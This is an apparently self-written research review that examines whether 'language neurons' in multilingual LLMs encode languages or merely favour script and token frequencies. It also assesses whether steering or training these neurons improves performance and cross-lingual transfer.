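Imagine a group of neurons that together add a fixed amount to the score of every token. The amount depends only on how much more common the token is in French than in English. If $f_F(t)$ and $f_E(t)$ are the token's frequencies in the two languages and $\lambda$ is the strength of the effect, the new probabilities are

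$$p_{\text{new}}(t) \propto p(t)\left(\frac{f_F(t)}{f_E(t)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Suppose the model has to translate "The cat sleeps" into an unnamed language, and the probability that its first token is "The" is 60 per cent, against 2 per cent for "Le". If "Le" is a hundred times as common in French as in English, "The" is a hundred times as common in English as in French, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the odds of "Le" against "The" rise from 1 to 30 to more than 3 to 1. The language neurons contain no information about cats or French grammar, but once the text begins with "Le", the rest of the model is likely to continue with "chat" because it has learned how French sentences go.

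Such neurons would meet every criterion for a French neuron without being one. They would probably fire mainly on French text, because raising these scores improves predictions there. Activating them would produce French, and suppressing them would raise perplexity on French but have little effect on unrelated languages.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes neurons with a similar function, called frequency neurons, which push a model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in its training data. They do this by adding to the residual stream along one direction that no single unit carries alone. A model could have similar directions for the token frequencies of individual languages, but the study does not test this.

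The token account is correct only if there are neurons that favour many tokens at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues list a neuron associated with "más" and "più", the Spanish and Italian words for "more". A neuron that fires only on such words is active on far too few tokens to pass LAPE's activity threshold, so LAPE's lists do not include single-word detectors.

Good translations are consistent with the token account. With its German neurons activated, Llama 2 7B correctly used the rather uncommon word "Hauptstrukturen" ("main structures") when translating a sentence about Machu Picchu. But it had already written "besteht aus drei" ("consists of three"), so it could have produced the noun from its ordinary knowledge of German.

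### Chinese and Japanese

Activating neurons for one language rarely overcomes an explicit request for another. Kojima and colleagues found one exception in Llama 2 7B. When the prompt asked for Japanese, activating the Chinese neurons raised the share of Chinese outputs from 0 to 96 per cent and BLEU against the Chinese reference from 1.3 to 14.9. Activating the same neurons when the prompt named no language gave lower scores, 76 per cent and 11.5, so the request for Japanese seems to have helped the switch to Chinese.

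This fits the token account well. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, often with similar meanings, so a request for Japanese also makes many Chinese tokens likely. French and German share an alphabet but far fewer whole words, and activating the French neurons when the prompt asked for German almost never switched the output to French.

But the exception is also consistent with the neurons representing languages, if the model represents Chinese and Japanese in similar ways. Kojima and colleagues report that the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap more than those of other language pairs in this model. They did not test whether Japanese neurons can override a request for Chinese.

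Tang and colleagues report an even more suggestive example. After they suppressed the neurons for Simplified Chinese in LLaMA-2 70B, its answer about climbing Mount Everest began with the same sentence as before, but in Traditional characters. Only three of the sentence's 17 characters changed, because the other 14 are the same in both scripts. If those neurons represented Chinese as a language, suppressing them should have had a broader effect.

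But the switch to English and the garbled place name later in the answer show that suppression affected more than the characters specific to Simplified Chinese. This is also a single example, and a model that is less likely to write Simplified Chinese may fall back on Traditional characters.

Chinese and Japanese also share many language neurons. Tang and colleagues found an overlap of about 25 per cent. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, 93 per cent of the Chinese neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also belong to at least one other language, and 58 per cent belong only to Chinese and Japanese. Suppressing these 232 neurons multiplied perplexity by about 3.5 on Chinese Wikipedia text and 2.5 on Japanese.

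French and Spanish are closely related, but they share only 13 per cent of the French neurons and 15 per cent of the Spanish ones. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated, so shared characters seem to matter more here than a common origin. This is some evidence that the neurons track script or tokens rather than language identity.

This evidence is not decisive, because a model can represent a language through a combination of neurons. If the shared group is active and the Japanese-specific neurons are not, that combination could represent Chinese even though hardly any single neuron does. The study also included no close relative of Chinese, such as Cantonese, so it could not compare the effects of shared characters and shared ancestry.

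### Overlap between related languages

Swedish and Danish share about two thirds of their language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, according to the counts in *Language Arithmetics*. A neuron that responds equally to both languages can't on its own determine which one the model writes. This overlap would be expected if the neurons represented common tokens, since the two languages share many words and word endings. But they also have similar grammar, so the shared neurons could represent features of Scandinavian languages that are more abstract than vocabulary.

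The pattern also depends on how neurons are selected. Average-precision ranking tends to exclude shared neurons, and neither shared characters nor common ancestry explains the overlaps that remain in XGLM-564M. French and Chinese overlap the most, with 93 neurons in common. Chinese and Japanese share only 27, while two random lists of the same length would share about 18.

Languages with their own writing system tend to have more language neurons, which seems to be evidence that script matters. The next table gives the counts from *Language Arithmetics* for Llama 3.1 8B when LAPE selects the lowest-scoring 1 or 5 per cent of neurons.

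| Language | Script | 1% | 5% | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 | 3.8 times |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 781 | 3,199 | 4.1 times |
| Chinese | Chinese | 681 | 2,286 | 3.4 times |
| Korean | Hangul | 556 | 1,484 | 2.7 times |
| Maltese | Latin | 617 | 5,043 | 8.2 times |
| Afrikaans | Latin | 455 | 3,803 | 8.4 times |
| Danish | Latin | 431 | 3,344 | 7.8 times |
| French | Latin | 269 | 1,786 | 6.6 times |

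At 1 per cent, Chinese has more neurons than Afrikaans and Korean has more than French. At 5 per cent, both orders are reversed. This is probably because neurons tied to a unique script have the lowest entropy, so LAPE selects them first, while neurons shared by Afrikaans and Dutch have higher entropy and are selected later. The neurons LAPE ranks as most specific therefore often seem to depend on script, but the counts are not evidence that languages in non-Latin scripts need more neurons. In LLaMA-2 70B, Chinese and Japanese have fewer than French and Spanish.

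### A model trained only on Persian

Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian text. They gave it 1,000 parallel sentences in each of eight other languages and looked for units selective for one language. They found none for English, French, German or Turkish, a few for Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and by far the most for Japanese.

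Script fits this pattern much better than historical contact, because the four languages without any units all use the Latin alphabet, while each of the other four is the only one that uses its script. Basirat and colleagues likewise suggest that the Japanese result may reflect the language's different script and how poorly a Persian tokenizer handles it. Historical contact can't explain the pattern, since Turkish and Persian have influenced each other for almost a thousand years, while Japanese has had no direct contact with Persian.

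The result may reflect how LAPE selects units more than how the model represents languages. As in the romanisation test, LAPE is unlikely to select a unit for Latin letters, since several of the languages use them. Classifiers that Basirat and colleagues trained on ParsBERT's internal vectors could still recover some information about which of these languages a text was in. The absence of selective units therefore does not mean that the model fails to distinguish the languages.

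The study is also only loosely comparable to the steering experiments. Its units are components of the vectors passed between ParsBERT's layers, whereas the steering experiments use feed-forward neurons. ParsBERT also does not generate text, so there was no output language to switch. Finally, a model that has never learned French is unlikely to represent it as a language.

### Varieties with much of the same vocabulary

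If the neurons mainly favour common tokens, switching between languages that share most of these tokens should be hard. The comparison of answer probabilities by Rahmanisa and colleagues fits this, since steering from Indonesian to Malay mostly did little better than chance. Steering from Indonesian to Dutch scored 100 per cent in all three models with the neurons set to their median values. With maximum values, however, one model reached 86 per cent for Malay, so some separation between Indonesian and Malay seems possible.

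The weak result only slightly favours the token account. Neurons that respond to both languages would make both answers more likely whether they represent vocabulary or something more abstract. Closely related languages are also difficult for methods that don't use neurons, as Qian and Scherrer found when they copied whole vectors.

Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, studied Modern Standard Arabic and the spoken dialects, which share a script and much of their vocabulary. They used LAPE to select neurons for each variety in two Arabic models, ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B. The average Jaccard similarity between the neurons for Standard Arabic and those for a dialect was only 0.09 in ALLaM and 0.14 in Fanar, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 between dialects. Most of these neurons therefore can't be neurons for Arabic letters or for words common to all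 varieties.

In ALLaM, about 70 per cent of the entries on the lists come from the last three layers. Elozeiri and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons do not mainly encode surface features such as spelling or local vocabulary. But neurons in the last layers also affect output tokens most directly, so their position fits the token account at least as well.

Steering with these neurons strengthened some dialects when the prompt was already in dialect, but it couldn't produce a dialect from a prompt in Standard Arabic. Adding a vector for the whole dialect to the residual stream worked in both cases. Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture only part of what distinguishes a dialect, and estimate that they cover 5 to 21 per cent of the relevant direction in the residual stream.

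Part of the failure may be due to weak activation of the neurons. The researchers multiplied each neuron's current value by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. If a neuron has a value of 0.05 on Standard Arabic and 0.8 on Egyptian Arabic, doubling raises it only to 0.1. Most language experiments set the neuron to its value in the target language, here 0.8, which would be a much stronger test.

In their experiments with vectors, steering only the first 10 to 20 tokens of ALLaM's answer worked about as well as steering the whole answer, so the model continued in the dialect by itself. Fanar had to be steered throughout. If activating neurons has a similarly lasting effect in some models, briefly making common tokens more likely could be enough to determine the language of a long text.

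### Tests that could separate the two accounts

The simplest test would be to build the imaginary neurons from the thought experiment. Without changing the model's real neurons, one would add a fixed amount to each token's score, larger for tokens more typical of French. The amounts should be scaled so that French tokens have the same total probability at the first step as they do when the French neurons are activated. If this produces French as often and translates as well as activating the French neurons, the steering results give no reason to think those neurons do more than favor French tokens.

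None of the neuron studies here includes such a control. The matched random neurons in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* were not chosen to promote the same tokens as the language neurons. Karne checked whether differences in token count between the two Serbian scripts explain how many features they share, and found almost no correlation (0.055). This rules out text length as an explanation, but not token identity or frequency.

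Rahmanisa and colleagues looked only at correct answers. Another useful test would be to check whether activating French neurons boosts incorrect French answers as much as correct ones. An equal increase would suggest a general preference for French vocabulary, while a larger increase for the correct answer would suggest that the neurons help the model express a particular meaning in French.

#### Direct and indirect effects

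A neuron can raise token scores directly or change what later layers compute. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) separated these effects for one German neuron in Pythia-70M, a very small model. To measure the direct effect, they set the neuron's activation to its average on English text but kept the outputs of all later components as they were in the normal run. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron unchanged and set the later components' outputs to their values from a run with the neuron suppressed.

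Suppressing the German neuron increased the loss on German text by more than 10 per cent, and its direct and indirect effects both contributed substantially. The direct effect is much like the one in the thought experiment. On average, the neuron strongly raised the scores of 188 common German tokens and barely changed those of 188 common English ones. The indirect effect came through neurons in later layers, which completed frequent three-token German sequences only when the German neuron was active.

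This is the best evidence that a language neuron can do more than favour common tokens, but it is limited. Quirke and colleagues deliberately chose sequences on which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one, and they compared German only with English, so the neuron might work just as well for Dutch. They also found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some point in training, but suppressing most of these had no noticeable effect. Whether a neuron fires on a language is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses that neuron.

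The evidence for larger models is only indirect. Andrylie and colleagues calculated which tokens language-specific sparse features promote directly. Features in later layers promoted recognizable vocabulary from their language, while those in earlier layers promoted generic tokens or a mixture of languages. If the earlier features help determine the output language, they probably do so through later layers.

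A steering experiment could make the same separation. It would activate the French neurons, hold all later layers at their unsteered values, and check whether the model still writes French. If it does, the direct effect on token scores is enough to produce French. The experiment would also have to track the rescaling step before the final scores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) shows that some neurons influence the output mainly by changing this step, although randomly chosen neurons do not. I found no such test of a set of language neurons large enough to switch a model's output language.

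#### Pairs of similar languages

Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but use different scripts. Formal vocabulary tends to come from Sanskrit in Hindi and from Persian and Arabic in Urdu. One could ask a model to write in Urdu script while activating neurons selected on Hindi in Devanagari. If the model kept the Urdu script but used more words typical of Hindi, the neurons would represent more than Devanagari tokens. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* includes both languages in its romanisation test, but no steering experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

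Norwegian and Danish allow a test in which the vocabulary stays the same. Norwegians often say "bilen min" ("my car", literally "the car my"), while the normal Danish phrase is "min bil". All three words exist in both languages, so a fixed change in token scores would not determine when "min" follows the noun. If activating Norwegian neurons in a Danish text made the Norwegian order more common while the surrounding spelling stayed Danish, a preference for particular tokens would explain the change poorly. Nobody seems to have tried this test with language neurons either.

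## Whether changing these neurons improves tasks in other languages

Language models do much better in some languages than in others. *Language Arithmetics* reports baseline scores for Llama 3.1 8B of 85 per cent in English but only 54 per cent in Maltese on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test. If a few thousand neurons hold most of the model's knowledge of Maltese, activating them or training them on Maltese text might narrow the gap with little computation. Some researchers also hope that a model could learn a task from English examples and then do it better in Maltese with the help of its Maltese neurons.

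### Three reasons for a higher score

A score in Maltese can rise for at least three reasons:

1. The model answers in Maltese more often. A correct answer in English may score zero, so switching the language raises the score even if the model knows no more than before.
2. The model has become better at Maltese, for instance after training on Maltese text.
3. The model makes better use in Maltese of something it learned in another language. This is cross-lingual transfer.

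Rahmanisa and colleagues' results illustrate the first reason. They had six models translate from English, either naming the target language in the prompt or not, and set each neuron to its highest average value on any sentence in that language. Across 96 combinations of model and language, activation raised BLEU by 5.2 points on average when the prompt did not name the language. When the prompt did name it, activation lowered BLEU by 0.4 points on average, and 66 of the 96 scores fell. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the model to write in the right language, which naming the language in the prompt can also do.

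There are exceptions. When the prompt asked for Turkish, activation raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 23.6 to 28.3, but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 32.7 to 26.7. Qwen's gain could come from answering in Turkish more often, if it sometimes ignored the request for Turkish without activation.

### Training the neurons on text in the language

For each language, Zhao and colleagues took the base version of Mistral 7B and trained only the neurons they had selected for that language, using next-token prediction on 400 Wikipedia articles. They then tested the model on mathematics problems, reading comprehension, commonsense questions and news summaries. The table gives the average score over the four tasks.

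| Language of the tests | Before training | Random neurons trained | Selected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

In a separate experiment with German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the gains ranged from 2.3 points on summaries to 4.4 on reading comprehension. These results support the second reason, that the model gets better at a language after training on it. They don't show transfer from English, because the training text was in the same language as the test.

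The English row is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons each belong to one language. It is the average for the four models trained on the other languages, and none of those models saw English text during this training. Yet English improved by 3.5 points, more than any language the models were trained on. If the Swahili neurons affected only Swahili, training them should leave English unchanged. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless take the improvement as a sign that different languages have separate neurons.

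The 400 Swahili articles probably didn't teach the model English. Training on them may have improved something that all the tests require, such as giving an answer in the expected form. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because PLND selects neurons with large effects, so training them probably changes the model more than training random ones. A fairer control would use Swahili text to train neurons selected for Thai.

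*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* used far more text, up to 100 million tokens for each of twelve languages, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali. It selected neurons with LAPE and trained all three weight vectors of each one. These vectors make up 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B. The random control used the same number of neurons, spread evenly across the layers.

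| Test | Before training | Random neurons trained | Language neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English, FLORES | 28.8 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| Translation from English, FLORES | 11.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| Translation into English, OPUS | 19.6 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Translation from English, OPUS | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
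| General knowledge and reasoning, in English | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

Training the language neurons raised translation scores by 4.0 points on average, and training random neurons raised them by 3.7, so the choice of neurons hardly matters for translation. It matters a lot for the other tests, where training random neurons lowered scores by four to seven points. The main advantage of training the language neurons instead is that it harms these scores less.

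This advantage could arise even if the neurons don't represent a language. LAPE's neurons are rarely active on most of the languages compared, and many are in the last layers. If they are mostly inactive on English too, changing their weights will have little effect on English. Random neurons from the middle layers are more likely to be involved in many kinds of task. Training random neurons that are in the same layers as LAPE's and equally inactive on English would show whether selecting neurons by language has any additional benefit.

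The weight changes fit the idea that language neurons mainly promote certain tokens. In the later layers, training changed the output weights three to five times as much as the gate and input weights. The neurons therefore still responded to much the same text, but training changed what they add to the residual stream and which tokens they promote as a result.

The study also compares its method with training the whole model, which lowered the average score on the target languages from 29.6 to 11.9. Full training is a weak baseline, however, because the resulting model scored only 20 per cent on a four-choice science test, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The comparison with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices, is more informative. Training the language neurons did better than LoRA on average, 33.0 against 28.4, but not in every language. In Welsh, LoRA scored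 31.3 and the language neurons 28.7.

Zhao and colleagues got worse results with 800 articles than with 400, and suggested the model was overfitting to Wikipedia. In the newer study, which used web text, more text improved results for five of the seven languages tested with different amounts. The gains also depend on the model. Scores rose by 21.5 points for Maltese in Aya Expanse 8B, but fell slightly for Georgian in Llama and for Slovenian in Mistral Nemo.

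### Learning a task in English and doing it in Hindi

To test transfer between languages, Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on two tasks using only English examples, then tested them on the same tasks in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it has to find the answer to a question in a passage. They tested XNLI in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, and XQuAD in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese, because models tend to do worse in these languages.

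They set the neurons for each test's language to their mean on that language, their 90th percentile, zero or their 10th percentile. The first two values are meant to activate the neurons and the last two to suppress them. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers for XNLI and of exact matches for XQuAD.

| Model and task | Language | Selection rule | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
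|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, XNLI | Urdu | LAPE | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Mistral Nemo, XNLI | Hindi | LAPE | 76.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, XNLI | Vietnamese | Percentile | 80.5 | 67.4 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1, XQuAD | Chinese | LAPE | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, XQuAD | Chinese | Percentile | 56 | 61 | 56 | 55 | 50 |
| Mistral Nemo, XQuAD | Vietnamese | LAPE | 39 | 42 | 40 | 13 | 11 |

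Activation improved the XNLI score in only five of 24 cases, by at most 0.6 points. On XQuAD it raised the number of exact matches in four of 24 cases, by at most five points. The losses were often much larger. No combination of selection rule and value helped consistently, so activating these neurons this way seems unlikely to be useful for improving transfer.

The drop in exact matches in Chinese overstates how much the answers worsened. An exact match must reproduce the reference answer character for character, while the F1 score gives credit for partial overlap. When Llama's exact matches fell from 56 to 10 per cent, its F1 score fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. In Mistral Nemo, the same intervention reduced exact matches from 47 to 24 per cent, but F1 only from 74.9 to 74.0. The models' answers evidently still came from roughly the right part of the passage, but included slightly too much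 or too little of it.

#### Zeroing and perplexity

Mondal and colleagues also report that setting the neurons to zero raises perplexity considerably without a comparable loss on the tasks. This is true of XNLI, where the score fell by about one point on average under either selection rule, and of XQuAD with the percentile rule. But zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered exact matches on XQuAD by 20 points on average, with a loss in every case. In Hindi, zeroing them did more harm than setting them to the 10th percentile in both models.

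The difference between the tasks makes sense if LAPE's neurons matter more for writing a language than for understanding it. In XNLI the model only has to choose one of three labels, whereas in XQuAD it has to give an answer in the words of the passage. A model can become much worse at predicting Hindi text, which raises perplexity, and still correctly label two Hindi sentences as contradictory.

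#### Are the neurons doing two jobs?

The study's explanation for the losses is that the neurons are polysemantic: a Hindi neuron also carries information the model needs for the task, and overwriting its value erases that information. This is plausible, but the XNLI results don't fit it well. Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it contributes, including any task information, so zeroing should do at least as much damage as any other fixed value. Yet in Mistral Nemo's Hindi test, zeroing the neurons lowered the score by 1.2 points, while setting them to the mean lowered it by 6.3. Most of the damage must therefore come from what the neurons add at the new value, rather than from the loss of what they normally add.

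The XQuAD results fit the explanation better, because zeroing LAPE's neurons greatly reduces performance there. But the model might need those neurons only to produce the language. Changing matched random neurons during the tests would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the study used random neurons only in its training experiments.

Activation might also fail to help because a Hindi question already activates the Hindi neurons. Replacing their values with the Hindi mean hardly changes their overall level, so it isn't clear where an improvement would come from. Suppression results such as those of *CRANE* can't settle this, because a model can need these neurons without benefiting from activating them more.

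#### Training the Hindi neurons on English

Mondal and colleagues then also trained the language neurons. The table below gives XNLI accuracy in Llama 3.1 with LAPE, without any intervention during the test.

| Neurons trained, in addition to attention | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English neurons | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Neurons of the test language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
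| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Random neurons | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

Training the language neurons did no better than training random neurons or none at all. The random set had only ten neurons per layer, so it doesn't match the language neurons in number or position. This mismatch hardly matters here, because there was no gain to check against a control.

The training data may explain why nothing happened. All the examples were in English, and the gradient that changes a neuron's output weights depends on the neuron's value:

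$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out}}} = \sum_t a_t\, g_t$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $a_t$ is the neuron's value at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. A Hindi neuron with values close to zero on English text gets almost no training signal. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, was also very low for XNLI, at one millionth. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* used a rate a hundred times higher. The attention layers were learning the task anyway, and Mondal and colleagues suggest that this was enough.

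The later study gives two other reasons for the earlier study's limited gains: it used high-resource languages, and it trained LoRA modules instead of training the neurons' weights directly. Both may have contributed. But the two studies also tested different things. The later one trained Welsh neurons on Welsh text to improve the model's Welsh, while the earlier one trained Hindi neurons on English examples to improve a task in Hindi, so their results don't contradict each other.

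### Gains from adding to the neurons' values

*Language Arithmetics* appears to contradict Mondal and colleagues. It added each neuron's mean activation on a language to the neuron's current value, and reports gains of up to 10 to 20 per cent, or no change, for most language pairs on translation, XQuAD, XNLI and Belebele. Activating the neurons of the test language or a related language usually helped. The study gives three reasons for the difference: it tested more languages, addition preserves more of the context than replacement, and its models had not been trained on the tasks in any language.

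Testing more languages can't be the whole explanation, because both studies include Hindi and Urdu. Addition may well be gentler than replacement, but the study compared the two only in its language-forcing experiment, not on these tasks. The lack of task training probably matters most, but it also makes the gains much harder to interpret.

#### Scores below chance

In experiments by Mondal and colleagues, Llama 3.1 initially scored 13.0 per cent on XNLI in Urdu and 28.9 per cent in Hindi, below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. After task training in English, it scored 70.0 and 75.0 per cent, so a lack of Urdu or Hindi can't be the main problem. More likely, the model often failed to give one of the three answers before task training.

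Suppose the model gives valid answers to 39 per cent of the Urdu questions, and all of them are guesses. It then scores 13 per cent. If an intervention raises the share of valid answers to 60 per cent, the score rises to 20 per cent, even though the model is still guessing. Raising the share to 100 per cent would add another 13 points.

This could explain why Hindi and Urdu gained from activating almost any language's neurons. *Language Arithmetics* attributes these gains to polysemantic neurons. But Urdu is not among its 21 languages, so the study has no set of Urdu neurons, and XNLI is its only test that includes Urdu. All the gains in Urdu therefore come from activating other languages' neurons on a test where the model started far below chance, and where almost any change that leads to more valid answers would help.

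Mistral Nemo is similarly weak in Hindi. It scored 35.7 per cent on Belebele in Hindi, compared with 75.1 in Arabic, while Llama scored 67.0 in Hindi. Again, the model may have had trouble with the form of the answer. This explanation fits the question-answering results less well, since both models' Hindi baselines there are unremarkable. Mistral Nemo's XNLI scores were close to chance in every language, including English, so they are weak evidence about its understanding.

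#### Wrong-language answers and the missing control

Some of the other gains may come from the model answering in the right language more often. *Language Arithmetics* does not report the language of the baseline answers, and it describes the translation test partly as a check on whether changing the neurons can make the model use the correct language. The XQuAD instructions were in English, so a model might answer in English when asked about a Hindi passage and get no credit.

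The results across tasks fit this explanation. Gains were most consistent in translation and question answering, where the language of the answer affects the score. They were mixed on Belebele, where the answer is a letter, and on XNLI, where it is a number or a label. If changing the neurons improved the model's understanding, the gains on these two tests would probably be clearer too.

The task experiments also had no control with random neurons. Even changing Chinese or Tibetan neurons improved results in some Romance and Germanic languages. The study attributes this to the size of those neuron groups and their partial overlap with other languages, but changing random neurons might have had the same effect. Repeating the experiment with random neurons, and counting only valid answers in the right language, would show how much of the gain remains. Without this test, the results are not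 good evidence of transfer.

### A language's own neurons and those of other languages

Rahmanisa and colleagues also tested their six models on factual knowledge (Include-lite), working out what a pronoun refers to (XWinograd) and choosing a plausible cause or effect (XCOPA). They activated the neurons of either the test language or another language. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

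| Test | Neurons of the test language | Neurons of another language |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| XWinograd | +0.2 | −5.5 |
| XCOPA | −0.1 | −3.3 |

The average gain in accuracy from activating a language's own neurons is close to zero, although Rahmanisa and colleagues emphasize gains of up to 10 per cent. Accuracy on XCOPA improved for some languages with little training data, including Quechua and Swahili, particularly in the SeaLLMs models. With 18 languages and several models and tests, some combinations will improve by chance, so these gains need confirmation on new questions.

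The losses from changing another language's neurons are more consistent. Only the smallest SeaLLMs model gained on average, by 0.5 points on Include-lite, and every model lost on the other two tests. Related languages such as Indonesian and Malay helped each other only sometimes.

The two columns probably differ in part because the interventions differ in size. Japanese neurons are already active on a Japanese question, so setting them to a high Japanese value is a smaller change than setting Russian neurons to a high Russian value. The larger change pushes the model towards the wrong language and may disturb its reasoning. Xie and colleagues showed that activating language neurons can also change the content of an answer.

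Activating English neurons also reliably lowered accuracy on XWinograd in other languages. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these neurons play a part in reasoning, but if so, one might expect activating them to help. It seems at least as likely that they push the model towards English words when the rest of the sentence is in Japanese or Portuguese.

They had selected the neurons using FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. To check whether this dataset was the problem, they repeated the selection on XWinograd itself. This did not help either, though XWinograd contains much less text, which may have made LAPE less effective.

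### Using shared neurons to choose a language for the prompt

Neurons that languages share might help with transfer even if neurons specific to one language don't. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) pursued this idea in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* and got positive results. They used the shared neurons to choose a bridge language, which they then named in the prompt, but they didn't change any neuron values.

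For a word translation from Arabic into Hebrew, for example, the prompt can specify English as an intermediate step. This alone raised Llama 3's accuracy from 47.0 to 64.5 per cent. To choose the intermediate language from six European candidates, the method finds the neurons most often active on both Arabic and Hebrew. It then measures how strongly their activity in the middle layers depends statistically on the activity of each candidate language's own neurons, and picks the candidate with the strongest dependence.

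Over 15 language pairs and two models, the method improved word translation by 6.0 points and reading comprehension by 5.3. This is evidence of transfer, in which the model uses its knowledge of one language to do better in another. But the gain comes mainly from having a bridge language, rather than from choosing a particular one. On the 12 pairs that don't include English, word translation improved by an average of 6.9 points with the chosen bridge and 7.0 when English was always the bridge.

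| Average gain in word translation, 12 pairs | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge chosen from neurons | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| Always English | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Choosing the bridge language by its neurons helped in a few cases. For Indonesian to Hebrew, Llama gained 16.6 points with the chosen bridge and 9.3 with English. In Mistral, the method's choice for the same pair lowered the score by 3.3 points, while English raised it by 2.2. The study shows that a model can benefit from a third language in the prompt but gives little reason to inspect neurons before choosing one. Xu and colleagues note that English is a cost-effective default.

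### Blending values instead of overwriting them

*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) addresses the loss of information caused by replacing a neuron's value. Its method, CLAS, instead blends the current value with a new one. With equal weights, for example, a current value of 0.2 and a new value of 0.8 would give 0.5, and a token with a higher current value would still end up higher. The study reports that carefully controlled steering of this kind can improve cross-lingual transfer, and that its direction and strength both matter.

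This is the most direct challenge to the conclusion of Mondal and colleagues, who used fixed values and so could not make such adjustments. However, CLAS tunes one parameter for each task, which can make an intervention look better than it is. If one tries ten strengths on the same questions and reports the best, that one will often beat the unmodified model by chance. The parameter must therefore be chosen using separate questions, and random neurons should be tuned the same way for comparison.

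The study argues that transfer depends on keeping the model's representations of different languages apart. Earlier work by Sundar and colleagues instead used language neurons to bring these representations closer together, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* found that successful training made them more similar. The internal states for a sentence and its translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.905 after training the language neurons, compared with 0.875 after training with LoRA.

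These findings may be compatible. The similarity figures compare sentences only with their own translations, so they don't show whether the model still represents the languages differently. Two sentences can have similar representations of their meaning and still differ clearly in a part that indicates the language. If so, interventions that leave the language part unchanged might improve transfer, and activating language neurons would be a poor way to improve it.
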